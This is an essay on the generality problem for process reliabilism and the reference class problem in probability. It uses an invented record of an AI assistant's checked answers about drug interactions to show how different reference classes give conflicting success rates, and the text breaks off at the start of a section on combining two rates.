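# The Generality Problem and the Choice of a Reference Class for a Source's Reliability

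## A source's track record and the many classes one claim belongs to

A source's reliability is the share of its claims that are true, or would be true, over some range of cases. A source can be a person, an instrument, or an AI system together with its settings and tools. Most people cannot check most of what they hear, so they rely on a source's track record, meaning the past claims that someone has checked and how many of them turned out true. A track record bears on a new claim only through a class that includes both the past claims and the new one. Any claim belongs to many such classes, and the source's success rate can differ widely between them.

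Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call this difficulty the generality problem, because a description of how a belief came about can be more or less general. Philosophers of probability call it the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases whose success rate serves as the probability for a new case.

### From a rate to a single claim

The inference from a source's record to a new claim has a standard form, called the statistical syllogism. If a certain proportion of a class has some feature, and an individual belongs to that class, then the probability that the individual has the feature equals that proportion. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbor's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Insurers, weather forecasters and doctors reason this way every day, and so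 does anyone who trusts a source on its record. Most of the source's past claims of a certain kind were true, and the new claim is of that kind, so it is probably true.

The inference is weaker than a deduction because its conclusion is only probable and because learning more about Flint can undermine it. From "all dogs are mammals" and "Flint is a dog" it follows that Flint is a mammal, whatever else one learns about Flint. In the flea argument, however, it matters that Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and a brown dog, since each of those groups may have its own rate of fleas. Someone who learns that the rate among dachshunds is 20%, say, no longer has a good reason to stop at 0.05, though both of the original premises are still true.

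Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, illustrated the resulting puzzle with a man named Jones. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and men in that group have some probability *r* of living another fifteen years. He is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and for that older group the probability is *s*, which is lower. The two inferences give Jones different chances of survival, though all their premises are true. Rudolf Carnap, Carl Hempel and others replied that a reasoner must use the total available evidence, which here puts Jones between fifty-five and sixty. Suppes distrusted this reply because people constantly estimate probabilities, as when forecasting rain or catching a ball, without listing everything they know, and because deductive logic has no comparable requirement.

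His own solution was to state each conclusion relative to its evidence, which removes the contradiction. The probability is *r* relative to the first fact about Jones and *s* relative to the second, and these statements no more conflict than "it rained yesterday" and "it is dry today." But a company selling Jones an annuity has to quote him one price, and knowing that *r* and *s* are compatible does not help it choose that price.

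### Why only types have success rates

The statistical syllogism needs a rate, which a single event does not have. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the relevant distinction, between types and tokens, in 1906. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* explains it with a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains four word tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper, but two word types. Some statements are true of a type but of none of its tokens, such as the statement that pain is common after surgery.

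A process token is the one-off chain of events that produced a particular belief or answer, and a process type is a repeatable kind to which the token belongs. Alston (1995) observed in *How to Think about Reliability* that a token occurs once and yields one belief, which is either true or false, so it has no success rate. Only something that has many instances, or could have them, can be right most of the time. Alston extended the point to people, clocks and encyclopedias. A clock is not a repeatable event, but people can consult it many times, and its reliability concerns how those consultations turn out. Similarly, an AI assistant's success rate belongs to a class of its answers, such as its answers to arithmetic questions, rather than to the single answer it gave at ten past three this afternoon.

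### Reliability as a theory of justified belief

Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar idea about knowledge in 1931, but the theory of justification dates from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman began with wishful thinking, hunches, confused reasoning and hasty generalization, which almost everyone counts as bad ways of forming beliefs and which tend to lead to error. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, and almost everyone counts them as good. He explained this pattern by proposing that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of whatever caused it.

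The proposal also fits the judgment that some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, and hasty looks at distant things do go wrong more often. Goldman did not require a process to be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. He did not name a minimum rate of true beliefs; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half and allows it to be less than 1. For processes that start from other beliefs, he used a conditional standard, which requires a sufficient share of the outputs to be true when the inputs are true. Reasoning can meet this standard even when it starts from a false premise. An assistant that reads an answer off a document is in a comparable position, since it can read the document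 accurately and still give a wrong answer because the document is mistaken.

The theory does not obviously apply to AI systems. Goldman decided, "with some hesitation," to count only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, and an AI system's computations happen outside it. Later philosophers relaxed this restriction. Sanford Goldberg argued that when a hearer believes a speaker, the hearer's justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker came by the belief. Computational reliabilism similarly extends the theory to algorithms. *Beyond transparency* (2025) gives a version on which a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) claims more cautiously that reliability gives the user reasons to act on outputs and to reason from them, and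 that further evidence can overturn those reasons.

### Frequency and tendency

"Reliable" can refer to an actual frequency, the share of truths among the beliefs or answers a process produces. It can also refer to a tendency, the share of truths the process would produce over a suitable range of cases, whether or not those cases arise. Goldman left the choice open, arguing that people ordinarily expect the two to agree and so have no settled view about which they mean.

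A source's track record can differ from its reliability when the source has had little use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a man, blind from birth, who gains perfect sight through surgery. He wakes up, mistakes a realistic stuffed cat for a live one, and dies of fright. His eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, so its success rate was zero, but it would be odd to call it unreliable. Alston thought such cases left little room for dispute. A new thermometer can be reliable before anyone uses it, and so can an atlas that nobody ever opens, just as a rubber band can be elastic without anyone stretching it. He defines a process type as reliable when it would produce mostly true beliefs across many different situations "of the sort we typically encounter." A thermometer can therefore be reliable even though it would fail on the surface of the sun.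 *Beyond transparency* agrees with Alston and treats an algorithm's reliability as more than its track record.

If that is right, a track record is only evidence of reliability, and the evidence can be poor. Alston asked for many test cases, especially where the subject matter varies a lot, and for cases that differ in the respects that matter. A test of skill in arithmetic, for example, should include more than easy sums. Even a large and varied record can mislead if conditions change. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions can fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in real use. The process may change too. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a record going back that far understates how much to trust tomorrow's forecast. An AI assistant can change just as much with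 a single update.

The word "typically" in Alston's definition also leaves open which cases count. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, considers a user who forms beliefs from the output of an AI system. Such a system is usually reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs, and Buijsman argues for measuring its reliability over a restricted range. Defining reliability as a tendency still requires choosing a class, because tendencies always belong to types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, note that their objection to the theory arises on either reading.

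### An invented record of 1,000 answers

In an invented example, a user asks an AI assistant whether two medicines interact. The assistant has the text of a reference work open as it writes its answer. The user will act on the answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be correct. People have checked 1,000 of the assistant's earlier answers, and 920 were correct.

| Class of past answers | Checked | Correct | Success rate | Verdict at 90% |
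|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,000 | 920 | 92% | Act |
| Medicine | 200 | 170 | 85% | Do not act |
| Drug interactions | 20 | 13 | 65% | Do not act |
| Document open, any field | 300 | 285 | 95% | Act |
| Drug interactions, document open | 2 | 2 | 100% | Act |

The new answer belongs to all five classes. A user who relies on the whole record would act on the answer, but one who narrows the record by subject would not, and narrowing it a second time strengthens the case against acting. If the user also takes the open document into account, acting is the better choice again.

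The 92% is an average over subjects in which the assistant's accuracy differs. It was right in 85% of its 200 medical answers and in about 94% of the other 800 (750 correct). Accuracy also varies within medicine. Without drug interactions, the medical rate rises to 87% (157 of 180). Among the drug-interaction answers, those the assistant gave without a document were right 61% of the time (11 of 18). All of these figures can be correct at once, just as Suppes's *r* and *s* can, and the user still has to decide whether to rely on the answer.

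Hans Reichenbach, whose work shaped the modern debate on reference classes, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule favors drug interactions over medicine, and medicine over the whole record, because each class lies inside the next. It does not decide between drug interactions at 65% and open documents at 95%, because neither class contains the other. Thorn gives a parallel case in which a dog named Flint belongs to both the small breeds and the boarhounds. Of the small breeds, 60% live to twelve, and of the boarhounds, 40% do, but there are no figures for dogs that are both.

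The user knows both the subject of the question and that the document was open, so the requirement of total evidence favors the figure for the overlap of those two classes. But that figure is based on only two past answers, both correct. Even if the assistant's true rate on such questions were only 65%, it would get two independent answers right 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). This perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the rate exceeds 90%, and the user would need many more checked answers to narrow the range of plausible rates.

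The table could also include many more classes. The assistant gave some of its answers on a Wednesday, some in under fifty words, and some to questions with a spelling mistake, and each of these classes has its own success rate. Nearly everyone would ignore the Wednesday rate and want to know about the document. That agreement offers some guidance, but it doesn't give us a rule for choosing a class. Intuition doesn't settle the cases in the middle of the table, where the subject of a question and the way the assistant answered it both seem to matter and the two rates are thirty points apart.

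The whole record covers only claims that someone could check. If checkable questions tend to be easier, all five rates may be too high for the questions on which people most need help. Goldman made the general point that a belief about a whole population is less justified when it rests on cases from a narrow part of that population.

So the user needs to know which class bears on the answer about the two medicines. A second question is whether any fact about the assistant, the answer or the world makes one class the right one, or whether the choice depends on who is asking and why. A patient at the pharmacy might need only a sensible answer to the first question, but a process reliabilist has to address the second too. According to process reliabilism, whether the patient's belief is justified depends on the reliability of one particular type of process, so we can't use the theory to judge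 the belief until something determines which type that is.

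## The generality problem for process reliabilism

To solve the generality problem, a process reliabilist has to say which of a process's many types is the relevant type, the one whose reliability determines whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman gave the problem its best-known statement. They thought it was fatal to the theory and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak."

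### Smith and the maple tree

In their main example, Smith has good eyesight and knows the common species of tree. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple in plain view, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified, and a process reliabilist would like to explain this by the reliability of the process that produced it.

That process was a chain of events in Smith's eyes, optic nerves and brain. As a token it has no success rate, but it belongs to types that do. It was a visual process, and more specifically one in which a distinctive maple-leaf look led to the belief that a maple was near. Because Smith was looking through a window, it was also a process of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. Vision in general is fairly reliable, and going by a distinctive maple-leaf look is more reliable still. Naming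 trees behind solid obstructions usually fails, because most solid obstructions are opaque.

The list could go on indefinitely. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, includes vision on a Tuesday afternoon and vision while wearing clean Converse shoes. A description of the episode can mention or omit any fact about it, so ten facts allow 1,024 descriptions (2 to the power of 10).

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

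1. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it.
2. A process token has no reliability of its own. Only process types do.
3. Every token belongs to an unlimited number of types, which differ widely in reliability.
4. So process reliabilism implies nothing about any particular belief until something picks out the relevant type.
5. Nothing picks it out in an acceptable way.
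6. So process reliabilism fails.

The argument is hard to resist as far as step 4. A reliabilist could try to assess the token itself by asking how often that same chain of events would have led to the truth in other circumstances. Conee and Feldman doubt that a single chain has any such tendency. They add that if the chain always ends in the same belief, its reliability may depend on how often that belief is true, regardless of the quality of the thinking behind it. Talking about mechanisms instead of processes doesn't help either. When a judgment uses only black-and-white vision, the mechanism could be the whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or just the active portion of that part.

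Step 5 is less secure. Conee and Feldman looked for the relevant type in common sense, science and the context of the person judging, but didn't find it. They have to leave room for "a brand new idea," since a survey of the proposals available in 1998 can't show that no rule exists. Step 6 raises the question of how much reliabilists must explain to their critics. The dissertation *Reliabilism and the Generality Problem* describes the objection as resting on the reliabilist's burden to give an account of which types are relevant. A theory can be true before anyone has fully stated it, but until then it can't be credited with correct verdicts. This is a serious loss for reliabilism, because its apparent success with ordinary cases was the main reason to believe it.

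### Too narrow and too broad

Goldman noticed the problem in 1979, in the paper that set out the theory, and returned to it in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986). John Pollock discussed it in 1984, and Feldman's *Reliability and Justification* (1985) made it a central objection. In *Why the generality problem is everybody’s problem*, Bishop (2009) quotes Feldman's explanation of why the problem was easy to miss. Someone thinking about an example can first decide whether the belief is justified and then describe the process so that the theory appears to give that result. A critic can likewise choose a description that makes the theory look implausible.

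Feldman identified a problem at each end of the scale. The single-case problem arises when the type is so narrow that it contains only one case. Suppose the relevant type for Smith included the exact pattern of light on her retinas, the minute of the day and the state of every cell in her brain. Her belief would be the only case, and since it is true, the success rate would be 1. If a neighbor had swapped the maple overnight for a perfect plastic copy, her belief would have been false and the rate 0. If types are this narrow, every true belief is justified and every false one is unjustified. But a true belief can be unjustified, as when someone guesses a coin toss correctly, and a false belief can be justified, as when a doctor trusts a normally accurate test on the one day it fails.

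The no-distinction problem arises when the type is so broad that well-founded and badly founded beliefs get the same rating. If the type is simply vision, Smith's belief about the maple gets the same rating as the belief of someone who thinks he recognizes a cousin across a foggy valley. The 92% success rate for all of the AI assistant's answers has the same problem, because it covers both arithmetic and drug interactions.

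One of Feldman's examples shows how hard it is to find a process type that is neither too broad nor too narrow. A person sees something on a distant hill and believes both that it is an animal and that it is a mountain goat. She is probably better justified in the first belief than in the second, though she formed both from the same look under the same conditions. A type defined by her outward circumstances, however fully described, would therefore include both beliefs and be too broad. To separate them, a reliabilist has to add details about the belief itself or her mental processes, and each addition moves the type closer to a single case.

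### Three conditions on a solution

Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, meaning that some general rule picks out the relevant type. They compare a reliabilist without a rule to someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, but explains suitability only after each race, by pointing to some feature of the winner, so that the claim has no content. The requirement excludes choosing a type for each belief with the desired verdict already in mind, as well as using a list of considerations whose weights change from case to case. Frederick Schmitt had proposed five constraints on relevant types, for instance that they should be salient and belong to everyday psychology, and he let different constraints prevail in different examples. Conee and Feldman reply that, with that much freedom, one could get acceptable verdicts from a process's duration, its energy consumption,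 and the distance of its cause from the center of the earth.

They don't require the rule to be precise. "Justified" may be a vague word, and where there is no fact about whether a belief is justified, the rule can also leave the process type open.

A principled rule can still give absurd results, so its verdicts must also be defensible. Suppose a rule puts two processes in the same type whenever they lead to equally general beliefs. It would rate "this is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" alike because they are about equally general, even though most people can recognize a nearby giraffe and many would mistake a crocodile for an alligator. Sorting processes by the exact proposition believed is no better, because two people can believe the same proposition, one for excellent reasons and the other for none.

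Finally, a solution must stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. A reliabilist wants to explain justification by how a process works, described without terms such as "justified" or "good evidence." On evidentialism, the main rival theory, justification depends on whether the believer's evidence supports the belief. Conee and Feldman imagine a pseudo-reliabilist who recognizes only two relevant types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence." His rule is perfectly general, and at least an evidentialist would find its verdicts sensible, provided that beliefs of the first type are mostly true and beliefs of the second type are not. But he has to judge the evidence before he can assign a belief to either type, and once he has done that, the type's success rate adds nothing. Goldman's own list of trustworthy processes included "good reasoning," which has nearly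 the same fault.

This last condition matters to reliabilists because they set out to explain justification, an evaluative notion, in terms of causes and frequencies. Defining a process type by the adequacy of the evidence abandons that project, even if it yields correct verdicts. The condition wouldn't trouble someone who only wanted a correct account of justification and didn't care what it was called.

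### Everyday types and habits of mind

Common sense is the natural place to look for relevant types, since Goldman's list of everyday processes gave the theory much of its initial appeal. Smith's process fell under several everyday types (visual, perceptual, tree-identifying, daytime and indoor), each with its own success rate. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) treats part of the dispute as empirical, since it concerns how often people agree in their assessments of reliability. But agreement would help little if the type people agreed on mixed good beliefs with bad ones.

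Everyday process types group together beliefs that differ in justification. Goldman counted brief and hasty scanning among the poor ways of forming beliefs, but a glance at the back yard is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in it, though not a belief about exactly how many leaves the tree has. The obvious repair is to split the type, treating glancing to detect a large object and glancing to count small ones as separate processes. Conee and Feldman accept that combining everyday terms yields much narrower types, such as visually classifying a close, unobstructed, opaque object by species in bright sunlight. But beliefs of even this type differ in justification, because one viewer may be drunk or distraught, another may never have seen the species from that angle, and another may have reason to expect a visual trick.

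They add that there is no good reason to expect any such description, however long, to pick out only equally justified beliefs if it avoids epistemic terms. Their examples don't quite establish this. Drunkenness and unfamiliarity with the species are both everyday features, so a reliabilist could add them to the description. But if the reliabilist adds every difference that might matter, the type shrinks toward a single case, and common sense provides no rule for stopping sooner. James Beebe proposed a statistical rule, Alston and Jack Lyons turned to psychology, and others have appealed to the context of the person making the judgment.

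A reliabilist might try to avoid narrower types by using Goldman's conditional standard for processes that start from other beliefs. An expert and a novice may identify trees by the same process and differ only in the background beliefs it starts from. Conee and Feldman answer that nearly all adult beliefs depend partly on earlier beliefs, so the reliabilist would still have to say which types of belief-dependent process are relevant. If the relevant types are patterns of inference, the theory amounts to the familiar view that a belief is justified when it follows, by a good enough inference, from other justified beliefs.

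Habits look more promising than broad kinds such as vision. A naturalist and a beginner may look at the same tree from the same spot, and the naturalist's belief is better justified because she has better routines for telling trees apart. Alston sometimes described relevant types as habits, though this was not his considered proposal. But Smith may have several habits, such as concentrating when she makes careful visual judgments, recalling the trees known to grow in the area, and counting the points on the leaves. If she does all three while identifying the maple, no single habit produced her belief.

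Some justified beliefs involve no habit. Smith, for example, happens to notice a cardinal on a branch and believes that a cardinal is there. If a reliabilist counts seeing as a habit, the type is again as broad as vision. A single habit can also produce both justified and unjustified beliefs. Conee and Feldman describe Jones, who judges the theme of a philosophy article by reading only the last paragraph. He forms his belief in the same way each time, but it is justified only when the author states the theme clearly there. The difference between the cases is the content of the paragraph, which is Jones's evidence.

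### Whether rival theories have the problem too

Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification needs a rule for choosing types. If he is right, the lack of such a rule is no reason to give up reliabilism for a rival. His argument concerns reflective justification, which a belief has when the believer knows that she reached it by a highly reliable method. Anyone who trusts a source because of its track record relies on this kind of justification.

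His first case is a doctor, Sandra, who must judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within thirty days. She knows of a simple decision tree that classifies patients more reliably than doctors do. A patient whose minimum systolic blood pressure over the first 24 hours was 91 or lower is at high risk. If it was above 91, a patient aged 62.5 or younger is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if he also has sinus tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. Sandra applies the tree and concludes that her patient is at low risk. In another case, you know that someone is highly reliable about American history, and you believe her when she tells you that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. Both beliefs seem to be justified by what the believer knows about a method's reliability.

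Suppose Paula balances her checkbook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by pointing out that they belong to a very reliable type, the beliefs she formed between noon and five. If she got 99% of 3,000 sums right and then formed ten false beliefs about her future, 2,970 of the 3,010 beliefs of that type are true, or 98.7%. Her beliefs about her future are still unjustified. Bishop concludes that anyone who explains Sandra's justification by the reliability of the decision tree must say why that type counts and Paula's doesn't, which is the generality problem again.

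Bishop considers several replies open to an internalist, who holds that justification depends on factors accessible to the believer. The internalist could say that the relevant type is the one the believer decided to use, but Paula made such a decision too. The internalist could treat the justification as a simple induction (most beliefs of this type are true, so this one probably is), but Paula can give the same induction. Or the internalist could deny that knowledge of reliability contributes to justification, and say that the facts about the patient are enough to justify Sandra's belief. In the Lincoln case, however, you may know almost nothing about the order of the presidents apart from what your informant tells you. The internalist could also appeal to a basic principle that following certain methods justifies belief. Bishop answers that nobody has stated this principle, and that if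 someone did, reliabilists could use it to pick out their own relevant types.

In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replied that the problem is specific to process reliabilism, except that two other sorts of problem are essentially the same. He argued that an evidentialist can account for the justification in Bishop's examples without facing any similar problem.

The case of Paula suggests how such an account might go. She knows that she formed her hopeful beliefs between noon and five, but also that she formed them after she had stopped adding, with nothing to back them up. Her total evidence does not support them, even though one carefully chosen part of it seems to. Bishop's answer to the inductive reply is therefore too quick, because Paula's induction is like Sandra's only if both women ignore most of what they know. Conee also seems to be right that an evidentialist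 does not need a success rate, since evidentialism defines justification by evidential support and not by the reliability of a type.

But the evidentialist still has to say what a body of evidence supports, and this can be just as hard when the evidence consists of success rates. The user who asked about two medicines had two rates, 65% for the subject and 95% for open documents. Telling her to consider her total evidence doesn't settle how much confidence those rates support. So Bishop's argument shows that anyone who reasons from a track record has to choose a reference class, whichever theory of justification she accepts, though it doesn't show that every theory is incomplete in the way process reliabilism is.

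### Typing a process by its evidence

The case of Jones and his last paragraphs suggested that evidence separates good beliefs from bad ones within a type. In 2006 Juan Comesaña used evidence to define the types. He began with a distinction that any theory of justification needs, between having good evidence for a belief and holding the belief because of that evidence. In Beddor's illustration, the clues all point to the groundskeeper, and Hercule Poirot believes that the groundskeeper did it, but only because of his ouija board. Poirot's belief is unjustified even though he has good evidence for it. To explain this, a theory needs the basing relation, which holds between a belief and the evidence it is based on.

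Demircioğlu (2019), in *Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation*, separates Comesaña's argument into three claims: that every adequate theory needs the basing relation, that it is therefore legitimate to use this relation to solve a theory's problems, and that a reliabilist needs nothing else to solve the generality problem. On the resulting view, well-founded reliabilism, as Buijsman states it, a person's belief that *p* is justified if and only if she has some evidence *E*, she bases the belief on *E*, and the type "producing a belief that *p* based on evidence *E*" is reliable.

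This rule gives the right result in most of the examples so far. Smith bases her belief on the look of the leaves, so the day of the week and the windowpane are irrelevant to its type. The glance that justifies "there is a tree" but not a leaf count belongs to two types, because the two beliefs have different contents. The same is true of the beliefs about the animal and the mountain goat. Jones's good and bad paragraphs are different evidence. If Paula believes that she will be rich because the thought came to her between noon and five, her type is unreliable, because beliefs about wealth based on the time of day are seldom true. The rule differs from evidentialism because it uses the evidence only to identify the type, and the success rate determines how good that evidence is.

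*Solving the Current Generality Problem* objects that *E* may refer to a very specific body of evidence, which would make the type too specific. Smith's evidence could be described as "the look of maple leaves" or as the exact arrangement of color and shape in her visual field at that moment, which will never recur. The rule doesn't specify which description to use, so choosing between broad and narrow types now requires choosing between broad and narrow descriptions of the evidence.

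Another difficulty is that every belief in one of Comesaña's types has the same content. Conee and Feldman had pressed a similar point against very narrow causal types. If the content is a necessary truth, such as a theorem, believing it can never lead to error, so even a belief held for a silly reason belongs to a perfectly reliable type. Later critics extended the objection to facts that could have been otherwise, but not easily. Suppose someone believes that Lincoln was the sixteenth president because a tarot card suggested it. Lincoln was the sixteenth president in all the situations close to the actual one, so believing this because of the card never leads to error in them. If justification increases with reliability, no belief could be better justified than this one. A reliabilist could widen the range of situations to include some in which Lincoln lost the election of 1860, but would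 then need a rule for deciding which situations count.

Comesaña later gave up part of the view because of a related case, which Beddor retells. A trainee doctor sees a patient with a pattern of symptoms that only one condition can cause. The trainee doesn't know this, so the symptoms don't seem to support his believing that the patient has the condition. Comesaña now uses a notion of evidential probability that he doesn't explain in terms of success rates. Beddor thinks this gives up the reliabilist's ambition of explaining justification in other terms.

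Evidence-based types can also be too broad. Buijsman considers a user who believes an AI system's output and knows nothing else about the system. Her evidence is always that the system's output is *p*, whatever input it received. He cites tests of a vision model that identified a school bus correctly in its usual position but classified an overturned one as a snowplow. A user who can't see the pictures has the same sort of evidence both times, so typing by evidence can't separate the inputs the system handles reliably from those it doesn't. Perhaps that is the correct result for justification, since nothing the user knows distinguishes the two cases, but it won't help her decide how far to trust the system.

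In *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, Tolly (2017) defends Bishop and Comesaña against their critics. A parrying response argues that if reliabilists owe an account of relevant types, so does everyone else. Tolly thinks such responses are far stronger than defenders of the generality problem have appreciated. Comesaña's version starts from the secure premise that every theory has to explain what is wrong with Poirot's belief. It is more doubtful that every theory therefore needs an account of relevant types. To say that Smith bases her belief on what she sees, an evidentialist has to identify her evidence, but he doesn't have to decide which other cases count as having *the same* evidence. A reliabilist does, because otherwise he has no set of cases in which to measure reliability. Even a completely successful parrying response would show only that other theories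 share the problem, and reliabilists would still have to specify the relevant type for Smith's belief.

### Counter-evidence

The choice of type also affects an objection that philosophers usually treat separately. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, describes Consuela, who sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A normally reliable informant then tells her that the vase is white and that a red lamp is shining on it. He is mistaken, but Consuela has no reason to doubt him. She ignores him and keeps believing that the vase is red. Most people judge that her belief was justified before the warning and is unjustified after it. The warning is a defeater, which is counter-evidence that takes away a belief's justification. Simple reliabilism seems to wrongly imply that her belief is still justified, because vision in good light is as reliable after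 the warning as before.

Goldman's solution was to add the condition that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief had she used it as well. Consuela could have believed her informant, so her belief is defeated. Beddor's counterexample is Harry, who sees a tree and believes it is there. Harry is very good at predicting what Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, during his skeptical period, and he suspends judgment whenever he thinks of Unger's advice. Had he thought of it now, he would have stopped believing the tree was there. The process was reliable and available, but it is hard to accept that Harry's belief is unjustified merely because he could have thought about Unger.

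Loughrist (2021), in *Defeaters and the generality problem*, argues that no extra condition is needed, because the problem of defeaters is a special case of the generality problem. He compares defeaters to bad local conditions. Vision is generally reliable, but when someone forms beliefs by sight in a white-out blizzard, a good rule would pick out an unreliable type that takes account of the snow. Loughrist argues that any rule that handles such cases will also pick out an unreliable type when the believer has a defeater.

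An example with invented figures shows why this is attractive. Suppose that 99% of vases that look red are red, and that informants who blame a red lamp are right 90% of the time. Then only about 10% of the beliefs that people keep despite such a warning are true. If the relevant type is "trusting one's eyes after a credible warning about the light," Consuela's belief is unjustified by the reliabilist standard, without a separate condition about defeaters.

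It is hard to find a rule that chooses that type. Beddor points out that people would ordinarily describe Consuela's process as seeing, or seeing in good light, and leave out the ignored warning. A rule that admits only causes of the belief may also leave out the warning, because if Consuela thinks her informant is worthless, what he said has no effect on her belief. In a later survey, Beddor adds that even if a defeater always changed the type, someone would still have to show that the new type is always unreliable.

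The blizzard comparison also creates a difficulty, because it supports including the actual conditions in the type, and the light in Consuela's case is good. When the light is good, every warning about a red lamp is false, and a person who ignores such a warning will be right about the vase nearly every time. "Trusting one's eyes in good light after a credible warning" is therefore a reliable type, and it describes what Consuela did more fully than the type that omits the light. A rule that classifies her belief as unjustified would have to include the snow in one case but leave out the lighting in the other.

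## The reference class problem in probability

Philosophers of probability faced this difficulty more than a century before Goldman set out process reliabilism. They wanted to assign a probability to a single event, such as one man's death within the year, but they had frequencies only for classes of events.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The English logician John Venn raised the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). For Venn, a probability was a frequency in a long series of similar cases. He observed that everything has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many such series. In his best-known example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and his doctor has to decide whether to send him there. Venn made up the figures, but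 they are compatible, and neither group contains the other.

Reichenbach gave the problem its usual form and its name in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He defined a probability as the limit that a frequency approaches as a series of cases grows longer. A single event has no such limit, so he regarded its probability as a useful fiction, a number that people transfer from a class to one of its members. His advice was to take it from the narrowest class with reliable statistics. (Wesley Salmon later looked instead for the broadest class without statistically different parts.)

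*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates the rule with a baseball fan who wants the probability that the New York Mets will win their next game. It is a home game, Dwight Gooden will pitch, and Keith Hernandez will bat. The fan has figures for home games and for home games that Gooden pitched, but none that take Hernandez into account, so the rule selects the home games that Gooden pitched. If the fan kept narrowing the class regardless of the available data, it would end up containing only the next game, whose result he is trying to predict.

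How the rule applies to the invented record of 1,000 answers depends on what counts as reliable. The table gives a 95% interval for each success rate, meaning roughly the range of true rates that fit the data. (The calculation uses Wilson's method, and it treats the checked answers as a random sample of the assistant's answers of that kind.)

| Class of past answers | Correct / checked | Success rate | 95% interval |
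|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 920 / 1,000 | 92% | 90–94% |
| Medicine | 170 / 200 | 85% | 79–89% |
| Drug interactions | 13 / 20 | 65% | 43–82% |
| Document open, any field | 285 / 300 | 95% | 92–97% |
| Drug interactions, document open | 2 / 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

Suppose the user ignores the document. If twenty answers are enough for reliable statistics, the rule gives her 65%. If they are too few, she has to use the broader class of medicine, which gives 85%. Reichenbach set no minimum number of cases. The choice matters to a user who needs 80%, but not to one who needs 90%, because both figures fall short of that.

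Once she takes the document into account, she has two overlapping classes and the rule gives no answer. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* reports that Reichenbach accepted this, because he thought that no formal rule could settle such cases and that the only remedy was to gather data on the overlap. Here that would take at least 29 checked answers, all correct, since an assistant with a true rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of getting 29 right in a row. A patient at the pharmacy counter can't run that test, though the assistant's developer could.

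### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg made Reichenbach's rule precise in a theory he first published in 1961. He allowed the statistics for a class to be an interval. Two intervals agree if one lies inside the other, and otherwise they conflict. When the intervals conflict and one class is a subset of the other, Kyburg uses the narrower class. When the intervals agree, he uses the tighter one, even if it belongs to the wider class.

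In one of Loui's examples, the Mets win between 30% and 50% of their home games, but for home games with both Gooden and Hernandez the figure could be anything from 0 to 100%. Kyburg would use the figure for all home games. If the interval were 10–60% for the narrower class and 40–80% for the wider one, he would use the narrower class. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (2013) calls the first way of resolving a conflict the Superset Principle and the second the Subset Principle. It adds a Bayesian Principle, which brings in background rates.

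Intervals correct a fault in the simple rule, because a narrow class with hardly any data no longer displaces a wide class with plenty. But if two intervals conflict and neither class lies inside the other, Kyburg uses neither and looks for a third class. For the assistant, the intervals for "drug interactions" (43–82%) and "document open" (92–97%) conflict in this way, so he would use neither. He would also reject the figures for medicine and for the whole record, because drug interactions is a narrower class. That leaves the overlap of "drug interactions" and "document open", whose interval of 34–100% contains all the others and so conflicts with none. The probability that the answer is correct is therefore between 0.34 and 1.

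This is cautious, but no use to someone who wants to know whether the figure is above 0.9. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* makes the same criticism of all approaches that look for a single right class, since they give a trivial range when classes compete. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, call this a problem for Kyburg's own system and illustrate it with someone who has separate statistics for red berries and for soft berries. If she knew that the red berries in her statistics were all soft, she could ignore the figures for soft berries in general. Without that knowledge, she has two conflicting figures and no reason to prefer either.

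### Combining two rates

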